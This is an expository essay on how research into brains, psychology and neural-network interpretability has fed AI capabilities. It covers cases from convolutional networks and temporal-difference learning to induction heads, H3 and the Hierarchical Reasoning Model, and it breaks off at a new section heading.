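# How Research on Understanding Minds Is Turned into AI Capabilities

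## Explaining a mind and building one: the terms of the question

Some research sets out to explain how a brain, a mind or a trained neural network works, and other people sometimes use its results to build AI systems. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described a component inside language models that finds an earlier copy of the current word and predicts whatever came after it. They worked at the AI company Anthropic and gave safety as the reason for their research. That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, cited the finding in the design of H3, a rival to the standard architecture for language models.

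How often does research on understanding minds improve AI, by what routes, and by how much? If attempts to explain minds reliably speed up AI progress, then people who do this work for science or safety are also adding to *capabilities*, meaning what an AI system can do and how cheaply it can do it, whatever the purpose. If the progress comes mostly from bigger computers and engineers' trial and error, there is less reason to worry about that effect, and less reason to fund brain research as a way to improve AI.

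### Networks, training and attention

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called *weights*, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. The values that flow through the units are called *activations*, and they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights, and large models have many billions.

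Engineers set a network's weights by training rather than by hand. They choose a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples, and then lower it by *gradient descent*. For each weight w, the procedure calculates how fast the loss L changes as w increases, and moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η scales the step. After many repetitions, the network does the task well, using a method that no engineer chose. Computer scientists have therefore made systems that they do not understand, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*.

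A language model's task is to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Researchers often report how well it does this as *perplexity*, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a guesser would have to choose from to be as uncertain as the model.

Good prediction depends on combining information from many earlier tokens, and in the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, *attention* does this job. From each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the query of the current token i with the key of every token j up to that point, and the closer the match, the more of that token's value goes into the output:

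oᵢ = Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(qᵢ · kⱼ)

An *attention head* is one such mechanism with its own weights, and a layer usually has several. Each token must be compared with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. This is one reason researchers keep looking for replacements, such as H3.

### What kind of finding can an engineer reuse?

An explanation succeeds if it tells someone why a system behaves as it does and what it would do under changed conditions, whereas a product only has to work. The two aims can be very close. In the workshop proceedings *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (National Academies, 2024), the neuroscientist Jim DiCarlo calls the goal of neuroscience nearly identical to that of AI, since both fields want machines and theories that account for human abilities. But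 he also says that engineers have no built-in motive to model intelligence at every scale, from cells to behaviour, and mainly want the right output from the input they have. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, writing as neuroscientists at the AI company DeepMind, state in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that for an engineer "what works is ultimately all that matters".

The usual way to decide which parts of an explanation are worth an engineer's time comes from David Marr, a computational neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr held that understanding an information-processing system requires describing it at three levels. The *computational* level describes what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic* level describes the representations and procedure the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The *implementation*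 level describes how physical parts carry out the procedure.

Marr illustrated his levels of analysis with a cash register. At the computational level, it does arithmetic, so the order in which items are rung up does not change the bill. At the algorithmic level, it might add digit by digit and carry. At the implementation level, it consists of gears or transistors. Someone who learns only about the gears can copy that machine, but learning the procedure would let them build a register from other parts.

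The choice of three levels is a convention. Marr and Poggio's 1970s memo *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, which first set out the scheme, had four. Their claim that the levels are "nearly independent" matters more for transfer, because an algorithm that does not depend much on the tissue that runs it can move to a computer. Hassabis and colleagues rely on this point. They want the top two levels from neuroscience and treat the physical mechanism as less relevant, which is how they distinguish their approach from efforts that mimic neural circuits closely, such as the Blue Brain Project.

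Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) are less confident about which levels can be left out. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, they point out that it is very hard to predict which properties of the brain matter for the traits they care about, such as robustness, so relying on the upper levels alone may miss a crucial detail. They do not recommend relying on the lowest level either, because detailed biophysical simulation of a whole brain is probably many years off and wasteful of computing power.

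Even a good high-level explanation may give a builder little to work with. Ku and colleagues report an example based only on the training task. A network trained to predict likely text should do better when the correct answer is a common string, even where commonness ought to be irrelevant. Researchers found this effect in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, when they asked it to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29. A builder can use this explanation to anticipate errors, but it does not supply a better design.

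The induction head, the component from the opening example, fits the scheme awkwardly. Ku and colleagues classify it under implementation, as an artificial counterpart of a neural circuit, though they add that neural networks blur the line between the lower two levels. But Fu and colleagues mainly carried over a task, recalling what followed a given token earlier in the sequence, and built different machinery to perform it. The finding was made at the bottom level and became useful once it was restated at a higher one.

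There is a more radical possibility, which is that builders can do without all three levels. Tomaso Poggio, Marr's co-author on the memo, came back to the scheme decades later. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, added a level for learning, above the computational one, on the ground that someone who knows how a machine can *learn* to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without knowing what algorithm the machine ends up with. That is a fair description of how engineers now make language models. (The same essay dismissed deep learning networks as probably "just a distraction", so Poggio was right about the principle and wrong about the technology.)

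Ankit Patel, a neuroscientist and engineer, went further at the National Academies workshop, arguing that building powerful models no longer requires insight from neuroscience experiments, only more data and processing power. Patel cited "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to limit them in the long run. Patel suggested that grant reviewers should be sceptical of any proposal to advance AI through a brain experiment. But Patel also said that brains learn from far fewer examples than current models need, and that finding out how might lead to more efficient algorithms.

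### Why interpretability belongs with neuroscience

*Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Its "mechanistic" branch looks for the algorithm the network actually runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by many researchers in the field, describes the aim as understanding the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. A neuroscientist could describe the aim of studying the brain in the same way.

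Researchers also study brains and neural networks with similar methods. Olsson and colleagues could trace the circuits of tiny models almost completely, but not those of large ones, so they gathered indirect evidence. They compared this approach to that of a neuroscientist who watches a brain develop, studies patients with injuries, or alters brain function in animals. They followed 34 Transformers through training and carried out more than 50,000 *ablations*, removing attention heads to see how much they contributed. Ku and colleagues draw a similar parallel between optogenetics, which uses light to control chosen neurons in a living animal, and activation patching, in which a researcher replaces the activations at one place in a network to see how the output changes.

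The comparison is between the two fields' methods. Both study a complicated system that nobody designed part by part, and both work out its mechanism by measuring it and interfering with it. The comparison does not assume that language models have minds, experiences, or understanding in any rich sense.

Interpretability differs from neuroscience in two ways that affect how easily its findings become AI capabilities. First, neural networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by humans, so they ought to be much easier to understand than living things, as Potts (2025) notes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Second, a discovery about the hippocampus has to be successfully translated into code before it helps an engineer, while a discovery about a Transformer already concerns the kind of system engineers build. Both differences suggest that interpretability should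 feed into capabilities faster than neuroscience does. Yet Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, judge that interpretability had historically had little impact on capabilities, and count architectures based on the study of induction heads among a few recent exceptions.

### Absorption, spillover and dual use

*Absorption* happens when what understanding research produces or relies on comes to serve capabilities. Ideas are the most obvious thing to be absorbed, but tools, people and money can be too. An engineer who uses ablation to decide which parts of a model to drop has absorbed a tool. People are absorbed when they move from studying minds to building them, as Demis Hassabis did when he went from cognitive neuroscience to founding DeepMind. Money is absorbed when funds meant for the study of minds pay for engineering.

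These routes need separate treatment because one can operate without the others. A neuroscientist, for example, can join an AI company and never use neuroscience again. The H3 project had an author in Stanford's psychology department, and its many funders include a neuroscience fellowship programme and the US National Institutes of Health, but these connections don't show that knowledge about brains shaped H3.

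A *spillover* is a capability gain that results from research done for another purpose. For example, a spillover occurs when safety researchers explain a circuit and a different group uses the explanation to build a faster model. When Hassabis and colleagues study the brain in order to build AI and the AI improves, the gain is not a spillover, because it was the purpose of the research.

*Dual use* is a broader term that covers any result or technique that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Bereska and Gavves give the example of fine-grained editing of a model's knowledge, which can remove private data or dangerous information but can serve a censor just as well. Dual use concerns what people could do with a result, whereas a spillover has already happened. A spillover is not always harmful, since a cheaper model may do a lot of good. It is a drawback mainly for those who favour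 *differential development*, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

### Four tests for a claimed spillover

Claims about spillovers are easy to make and hard to check. Potts, who wants to defend interpretability against the charge of uselessness, says that the discovery of induction heads led to better architectures, H3 included. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the same episode as a warning about publishing such research, and one reply doubts that any advance of this kind has amounted to much. Four tests help to sort out such disagreements:

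- *Origin*: did the idea originate in understanding research?
- *Use*: did the builders actually use it?
- *Survival*: did the gain survive in large systems?
- *Counterfactual*: would it have come anyway?

Dates help establish whether an AI technique came from neuroscience, but the published record can hide neuroscience's influence or overstate it. Hassabis and colleagues say that AI researchers often import insights from neuroscience without saying so, so if they are right, a missing citation proves little. They also credit neuroscience with validating AI techniques, as when someone finds in the brain an algorithm that engineers already had. Validation may help a company decide where to put its effort, but it does not make neuroscience the source of the algorithm.

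A citation alone doesn't establish that builders used a finding, because it may be only decorative. The evidence is better if they say which design feature responds to which finding, and better still if an ablation of that feature loses the gain. Fu and colleagues provide the first of these two kinds of evidence for H3. They name two abilities that attention has and earlier rivals lacked, and describe the parts of H3 they added to supply each one.

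Most ideas for improving the Transformer fail at the survival stage, whatever their source. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) tried more than 40 published modifications under one shared set-up, on a model of about 220 million parameters, and found that many brought no improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) repeated the test with 20 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters, and ten of them at 3 billion. Only two of the gains at the smaller size remained significant after a strict statistical correction, and one of those two modifications made training collapse at the larger size in all three runs.

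Changes that last tend to bring small gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much computing power several widely used training choices save by removing them one at a time. Most saved less than a factor of two, and all of them together saved less than a factor of ten. Until someone tests it at scale, an idea taken from a brain or from the inside of a language model is as unlikely to succeed as any other.

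The last test measures the *counterfactual contribution* of a piece of research: how much sooner or better a result came because of it. If a rival group would have published the same design six months later, the contribution is six months, however many papers cite the original. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the research, so the evidence is indirect and consists mostly of other people who were close to the same idea. For H3, Fu and colleagues took one of their two diagnostic tasks from a 2016 machine-learning paper, and a key step of the design from linear attention, a variant of ordinary attention that needs less computation. Both sources were available to someone who had never heard of induction heads.

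A claimed spillover can therefore meet the tests of origin, use and survival and still have made almost no counterfactual difference. But a poor record so far is less reassuring than it looks. The same LessWrong commenter who doubted that any of these gains had persisted with scaling also noted that so few advances last that each failure is weak evidence, while a single success could have a very large effect.

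## Learning rules and network designs taken from brains and animals

Accounts of neuroscience's influence on AI nearly always begin with the convolutional network, which made computers good at recognising images, and temporal-difference learning, a rule for learning from delayed rewards. Both survived in large systems, unlike most new ideas. It is harder to say whether they came from the study of brains, because that depends on what their builders took from laboratory research.

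### The cat's visual cortex and the convolutional network

In 1959 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats that were shown patches of light. A *simple cell* responded strongly to light in one small part of the visual field and was suppressed by light just beside it, so it fired most for a bar or edge at the right angle in the right place. In 1962 they described *complex cells*, which also preferred a particular angle but kept firing when the bar moved a little. To explain the difference, they proposed that each complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different places.

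Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this diagram into a computer program. His 1980 program, the *neocognitron*, alternates two kinds of layer. Units in one layer detect a feature at a particular spot, as simple cells do, and units in the next respond if any of several neighbouring detectors is active, as complex cells do. With each repetition of this pair of layers, the units respond to larger and more complicated shapes, and their response depends less on where the shape is.

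Fukushima also assumed that every detector for a given feature uses the same weights, wherever in the image it looks. If x is the brightness of a pixel and f a non-linear function, the detector at row i and column j computes

yᵢⱼ = f( Σₐ Σ_b wₐb · xᵢ₊ₐ,ⱼ₊b )

The weights w, together called a filter, do not depend on i or j. Sliding one filter over the whole image in this way is called a *convolution*. It is based on the assumption of *shift invariance*, which means that a feature worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels fits into an image of 28 by 28 pixels in 576 positions. Sharing the weights across these positions reduces the number the network has to learn for that feature from 14,400 to 25.

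The neocognitron used its own procedure to learn features without labelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs kept the shared filters but trained them by gradient descent on labelled images of handwritten digits. This was the first practical convolutional network. Faster computers and much larger collections of images enabled such networks to dominate computer vision by the mid-2010s.

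Nobody seriously disputes that the builders knew the cat recordings and used them. Hassabis and colleagues describe several operations in these networks, including the pooling of neighbouring detectors, as directly inspired by the recordings. LeCun, one of the builders, co-wrote *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) with 26 others, and it gives Hubel and Wiesel the same credit.

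The dispute is about how much of the design of convolutional networks came from the recordings. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, finds that Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper contradicts shift invariance. The paper reported simple cells with receptive fields of many shapes. Some had a long narrow centre with wide flanks, others a large centre with slit-like flanks, and some had only two regions side by side. The fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees of visual angle. Hubel and Wiesel's 1974 study found that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze. Copying one filter across the image matches none of these findings, but it made the networks small enough to train.

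Flies would have been a better model for convolutional networks. Matsliah, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, sorted about 38,500 neurons in one optic lobe of a fruit fly into 227 types. The fly's compound eye has roughly 800 facets, which send signals to roughly 800 cells of one type. Those cells connect to about 800 cells of another type, following the same rule each time. This repeated wiring is close to what a convolutional layer does. The wiring diagram appeared 44 years after the neocognitron, so it can support the engineers' choice but cannot have inspired it.

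The layout of local detectors, pooling and repeated layers came from the cat recordings, while an engineer added shared weights despite the evidence against them. Zador and colleagues suggest that useful networks took decades to follow because the two fields had little to do with each other. That may be part of the reason, but the networks also needed computing power that nobody had in 1962.

### Conditioned animals and the temporal-difference rule

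The second transfer starts from behaviour. An animal that repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food comes to expect food when it hears the bell. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how this expectation grows:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − Σⱼ Vⱼ)

Vᵢ is the strength of the association between cue i and the food, and ΔVᵢ is how much it changes on one trial. The numbers α and β set the learning speeds for the cue and the food. λ is the strength that the food can support, and the sum runs over all the cues present. The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the difference between what the animal got and what it expected. If a bell already fully predicts the food, the error is zero and the animal learns nothing about a light added to the bell, as experiments on rats had found.

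The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event and ignores the order of stimuli within it, so it gets *second-order conditioning* wrong. Suppose the bell has reached a strength of 1, and the experimenter presents a new light followed by the bell, without food. With a combined learning rate of 0.5, the rule changes the light's strength by 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5, which would make the light a signal that no food is coming. In experiments, however, animals begin to respond to the light as if it predicted food.

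Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, working on both animal learning and machine learning, fixed this by comparing predictions at successive moments. At each time t the learner is in some situation sₜ and holds a prediction V(sₜ) of the reward still to come. One step later it has received a reward r, possibly zero, and holds a new prediction. The temporal-difference error is

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

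and the learner corrects its earlier prediction by a fraction α of that error:

V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + αδₜ

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner can detect an error before the food arrives, from a change in its expectation. When the bell follows the light, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 (with γ = 1), so the light gains value, as it does in animals.

In an example trial, a cue is followed by a delay and then food worth 1. The learning rate α is 0.5, γ is 1, and all predictions start at zero. Because the cue comes at unpredictable times, the prediction just before it is always zero, so the error when the cue appears equals V(cue).

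| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the delay begins | Error when the food arrives | V(cue) afterwards | V(delay) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the first trial the only surprise is the food. On the second, the start of the delay is already good news, because the learner now expects 0.5 from that point, and some of this value passes to the cue. By the third trial the cue itself produces an error. In the end the cue is the only surprise left. (The last column, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, is also what the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives for the whole trial. The temporal-difference rule adds the movement back through time.)

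Researchers have used versions of this rule ever since. Hassabis and colleagues list robot control, expert backgammon and the defeat of human champions at Go among the achievements that depend on it. They call its development "inextricably intertwined" with research on conditioning.

Gershman thinks this gives the conditioning experiments too much credit. Sutton and Barto's 1981 paper on conditioning and their 1990 chapter on the same subject drew on largely the same experiments, but only the chapter used the temporal-difference rule. If the experiments had been enough to suggest the rule, Gershman argues, Sutton and Barto should have had it in 1981. In between, they worked out what problem a learner with delayed rewards has to solve. Engineers had already used similar algorithms with some success, without knowing why they worked. Most of the brain evidence came later still. The best-known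 finding, from the 1990s, is that dopamine cells in monkeys first fire when an unexpected reward arrives and later fire at the cue that predicts it, much as in the table.

This argument shows that the data were not sufficient, but they may still have been useful. The prediction error central to the new rule was already in Rescorla and Wagner's equation, and second-order conditioning showed what was wrong with that equation. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, because Hassabis and colleagues count psychology as neuroscience, whereas Gershman's sharpest remark is that *biology* played very little role. Both can be right, since the temporal-difference rule took something from behavioral studies of animal learning but almost nothing from studies of the brain.

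### Backpropagation and replay

In the 1980s a group of psychologists and their allies, led by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, set out to explain human thought as the work of many simple units acting at once. They called the approach parallel distributed processing, and others called it *connectionism*. Most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols one step at a time, partly because they thought human reasoning worked that way. The connectionists offered small networks as rival theories of how people read words, form past tenses and understand sentences.

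Few people now remember them for those theories. They remember *backpropagation*, the method that makes gradient descent practical in networks with several layers. The difficulty is that a unit in the middle of a network has no correct answer to compare itself with. Backpropagation assigns it a share of the errors further on. If eⱼ is how fast the loss changes with the input zⱼ to unit j, then

eⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖ eₖ

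where k runs over the units that j feeds. The computer starts from the errors at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, and one such pass gives the gradient for every weight in the network.

Backpropagation is calculus, and nobody observed it in a brain. Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 thesis, more than a decade before the connectionists made it famous. Hassabis and colleagues credit the connectionists with being the first to see what it meant for intelligence. How a brain could do anything similar was still an open question in 2019, according to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*. So a project to explain the mind gave AI its central training method, but the method was a tool the theorists needed, not a result of their findings. A better candidate for an idea that AI took from research on the mind is the distributed representation, in which a word is a list of numbers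 spread over many units. Hassabis and colleagues trace its use in machine translation to connectionist models of sentence processing.

In 1995, McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores individual experiences quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which learns slowly. Replaying old experiences along with new ones lets the cortex learn the new without overwriting the old. DeepMind's deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, also uses memory replay, though for different reasons. It stores past moments of play and trains on random samples of them. Successive moments in a game look much alike, and a network that trains on them in order becomes unstable. Random sampling breaks up the sequence, and reusing stored moments lets the network learn more from each one.

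Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of these memory systems "directly inspired" experience replay. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced it under that name by 1992, for robots that learn, and DeepMind's first paper on the Atari agent credits him. The brain theory may instead have persuaded DeepMind that an older engineering technique was worth reviving. Research & Development World, a trade magazine, reports that Hassabis's co-author Dharshan Kumaran had worked with both McClelland and Hassabis on extending the hippocampus theory. That work makes an influence plausible, but it also gives Hassabis and Kumaran a reason to believe there was one.

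### Driver, inspiration or afterthought?

Zador and colleagues claim that neuroscience "has long been an essential driver" of progress in AI, and call for investment in research that combines the two fields. They concede that exchange between the fields is far less common than it used to be, and that where neuroscience still guides AI, the findings are often decades old. They see this as a missed opportunity because neuroscientists have learned so much since. A skeptic could take the reliance on old findings as evidence that most newer ones are of little use to engineers.

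Gershman's view is that brains loosely inspired AI researchers, while ideas flowed mostly in the other direction, into neuroscience. This is because researchers have to know what kind of structure to look for before they can find a computational principle in recordings of neurons, and in neuroscience that knowledge has usually come from outside. Information theory, for example, led to theories of efficient coding in the senses, and statistical decision theory led to models of how animals weigh evidence. Gershman agrees that inspiration is always loose and that no engineer would copy every detail, but points out that this makes the claim of inspiration nearly empty unless someone can say which details to keep.

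The link between a technique and the brain can be loose, as it is with dropout. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units for each training example, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the random firing of neurons. In The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the essay *NeuroAI* compares it to neurons that occasionally misfire, while *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* compares it to synapses that fail. When several biological explanations fit a technique equally well, none of them does much to explain where it came from.

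The attention mechanism in Transformers is a harder case for the neuroscience side, because so much now depends on it. Zador and colleagues call attention-based networks loosely inspired by attention in the brain. Hassabis and colleagues had a better case in 2017 for earlier systems that looked at an image in a series of glimpses, as a primate does. But Transformer attention compares every pair of tokens, which is not what cognitive scientists mean by attention. The second Transmitter essay adds that Transformer attention multiplies one set of activations by another, which is awkward to do with neurons, and that Transformers lack the ongoing internal activity that brains use to keep track of time. If the essay is right, the most successful architecture in AI is less like the brain than its predecessors were.

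Gershman proposes a more modest use for neuroscience, looking for *convergence*, which is much the same as the validation that Hassabis and colleagues describe. This is useful when benchmarks cannot separate several promising methods, but evaluating AI techniques is a much smaller role for neuroscience than guiding their development.

### What citations can show

Citations give some indication of which way ideas flow between AI and neuroscience, though they may not settle it. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) examined about 856,000 papers published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019. Only 26,374, or 3%, had an AI keyword in the title or abstract, though the share had reached about 10% by the end of the period. Since the 1990s, these AI papers have drawn mainly on technical fields such as computer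 science, while other neuroscience papers draw on biomedical and clinical work. A growing share of the citations to the AI papers also comes from technical fields. The researchers who write them form a separate community within neuroscience, which has become more isolated.

*A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (Fontaine, 2025) used a language model to map papers from the same journals by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. AI work clustered around the study of neurodegenerative disease, and AI tools from one subfield rarely spread to another. The Transmitter's tally, *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025), found a surge of AI research among the field's most influential papers.

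All three start from neuroscience papers, so they can measure how AI enters neuroscience but provide little evidence of the reverse. Even the finding that technical fields cite the AI papers is weaker than it looks. The list of journals includes *Neurocomputing*, which one of the two databases behind the list classes as computer science alone, so some of those citations may be AI researchers citing one another. Fontaine and colleagues also counted only citations within a year of publication and left out the conference proceedings where AI researchers publish much of their work. A count of that kind would have missed Hubel and Wiesel's influence on Fukushima.

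A better study would start from influential AI papers and look at what they cite, though it would still miss unacknowledged borrowings. Experiments are more informative than citations about how brain research contributes to AI, because they can test whether a system gets worse when a design feature that came from the brain is removed.

### A modern test: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 a Singapore company, Sapient Intelligence, gave other researchers an unusually good chance to find out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, presented a small network for solving puzzles, and took its design from three features of the brain: regions arranged in a hierarchy, slower rhythms in the higher regions, and feedback connections between them. The model has a fast "low-level" module with state z_L and a slow "high-level" module with state z_H. For an input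 x, the fast module updates at every step and the slow one only at every T-th step:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L)

The computer reads the answer from z_H. An outer loop then feeds both states back in for another round, up to a fixed limit. During training, the model gets a correction after each round.

With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training tasks, the model scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from two or three examples. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high had scored 34.5%. Wang and colleagues also compared their network with the mouse cortex, where activity in higher areas spreads over more dimensions than in lower ones. They measured this with the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances of the activity along its main directions. It equals n when the activity varies equally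 in n directions and in no others. The two modules had similar participation ratios before training. After training, the slow module's was 89.95 and the fast module's was 30.22, so the slow module's was about 3 times as high, compared with about 2.25 times for the higher areas in the mouse.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, so the network's resemblance to a cortex may not be the reason for its scores. Their comparison with an ordinary Transformer did not resolve this question, because they changed the architecture and added the mechanism for stopping the outer loop at the same time.

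ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran the missing experiments in August 2025 and reported them in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which the testers considered impressive for its size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When they replaced the two modules with a plain Transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the Transformer came within about five points without any tuning. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the extra computation that the hierarchical model uses. The outer loop mattered far more than the two-module design. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a separate study whose title resembles the original paper's, removed the slow module and got about the same performance from a deeper fast one.

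Wang and colleagues gave biological reasons for the outer loop too. They link its repeated corrections to brain rhythms that regulate when learning happens, and its stopping mechanism to psychologists' distinction between fast and slow thinking. But ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, an earlier engineering design, already combined repeated refinement with a learned decision about when to stop. The outer loop, which worked best, therefore has the weakest claim to come from neuroscience.

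Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the biological arguments, objecting that they made it very hard to tell which parts of the model helped. The paper offers a simpler interpretation, in which z_H is the current draft of the answer and z_L is the reasoning behind it. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model uses one small network for both. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for its predecessor. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. The paper won first prize in the paper category of that year's competition, according to the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

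Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations indicate which borrowed ideas reduced the model's accuracy. Restoring separate networks for the two states lowered Sudoku accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%. Restoring the original training shortcut, which corrects only the last step of each module, lowered it to 56.5%. Wang and colleagues had defended that shortcut partly by arguing that a brain could plausibly use it, since it needs no record of past activity. Choosing a biologically plausible method seems to have made the model less accurate in this case.

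One part of the original design has proved harder to discard. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the draft and the working into a single state, Sudoku accuracy fell to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, found a way to make a single state work. They let each part of it change at its own fixed rate,

s ← (1 − a)s + a · f(s, x)

with rates a that run from 1, which replaces the old value completely, down to 1/49 for the Sudoku puzzles. They read the answer only from the slower half. This beat the Tiny Recursive Model by 3.8 points on Sudoku and 5.4 on ARC-AGI-1, and equalled it on mazes. Without such measures, a single-state model got more than 99% of its training puzzles right and little more than half of the new ones. Glass and colleagues think that the slow path prevents this kind of memorising.

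So the hierarchy was dropped, but the mixture of fast and slow remained. Wang and colleagues took this mixture from the brain, though Glass and colleagues trace it to older engineering work on recurrent networks. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines the model's internals and reaches a similar conclusion. The hierarchy does not clearly improve Sudoku accuracy, but it gives the model two states with separate roles, and the slow state holds most of the information about the solution.

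None of this has been shown to hold up in large systems. Each training puzzle carries an identifying code, and the original model can handle only puzzles whose codes it saw in training. The smaller model also needs the right code. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy falls to zero without it, and that a vote over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle accounts for nearly 11 points of the model's score. Still, a mistaken explanation from neuroscience can lead people to a useful combination of parts. Jolicoeur-Martineau started from the brain-inspired model and might not have built the better one without it.

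### The bitter lesson and its critics

The usual general argument against borrowing from the brain is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, himself a co-inventor of the temporal-difference rule. Ankit Patel cited it at the National Academies workshop. Sutton draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers began by building in what they knew about how people do the task. This was satisfying and helped at first, but simpler systems that relied on massive search or learning later overtook theirs. Sutton attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps over the few years of a research project, but methods that can use more computing keep improving after the project ends.

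The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the same month that the human knowledge had not gone away. People had moved it into the design of the networks, and Brooks's main example was the convolutional network, whose designers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks also complained that these systems need far more examples than a child does, and a great deal of energy. Zador and colleagues make the energy argument with numbers. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate a brain would need some 5,700 years to use as much. (The comparison flatters the brain, since it leaves out the evolution that gave the brain its starting design.)

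Sutton and Brooks disagree less than it seems. In his essay, Sutton acknowledges that vision systems still use convolution. He objects to building in the content of minds, meaning what people know about space, objects or good chess positions, and recommends building in methods by which a system can find such things for itself. The temporal-difference rule is such a method, whatever its origin. A division into planner and worker is closer to content, since it is a view about how reasoning works. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, that division contributed little compared with the loop that simply applied more computation.

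Convolution lies between the two, and later work has tested it. In 2020, researchers at Google applied a nearly standard Transformer to images, without convolution's built-in assumption that every position is alike. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on up to 300 million. Fukushima's assumption had helped when data were scarce because it substituted for data.

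## Cognitive architectures: from models of human thought to software agents

The symbol-manipulating programs that connectionism challenged were often theories of the mind too. From the mid-1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, and offered them as explanations of how people do such things. Simon recalls in his National Academy of Sciences memoir of Newell that Newell chose to make the workings of the mind his life's work. Parts of their approach now appear in *agents*, programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, with tools and stored notes. It is less clear how much of the psychology behind that approach these agents retain.

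### Programs as theories of thinking

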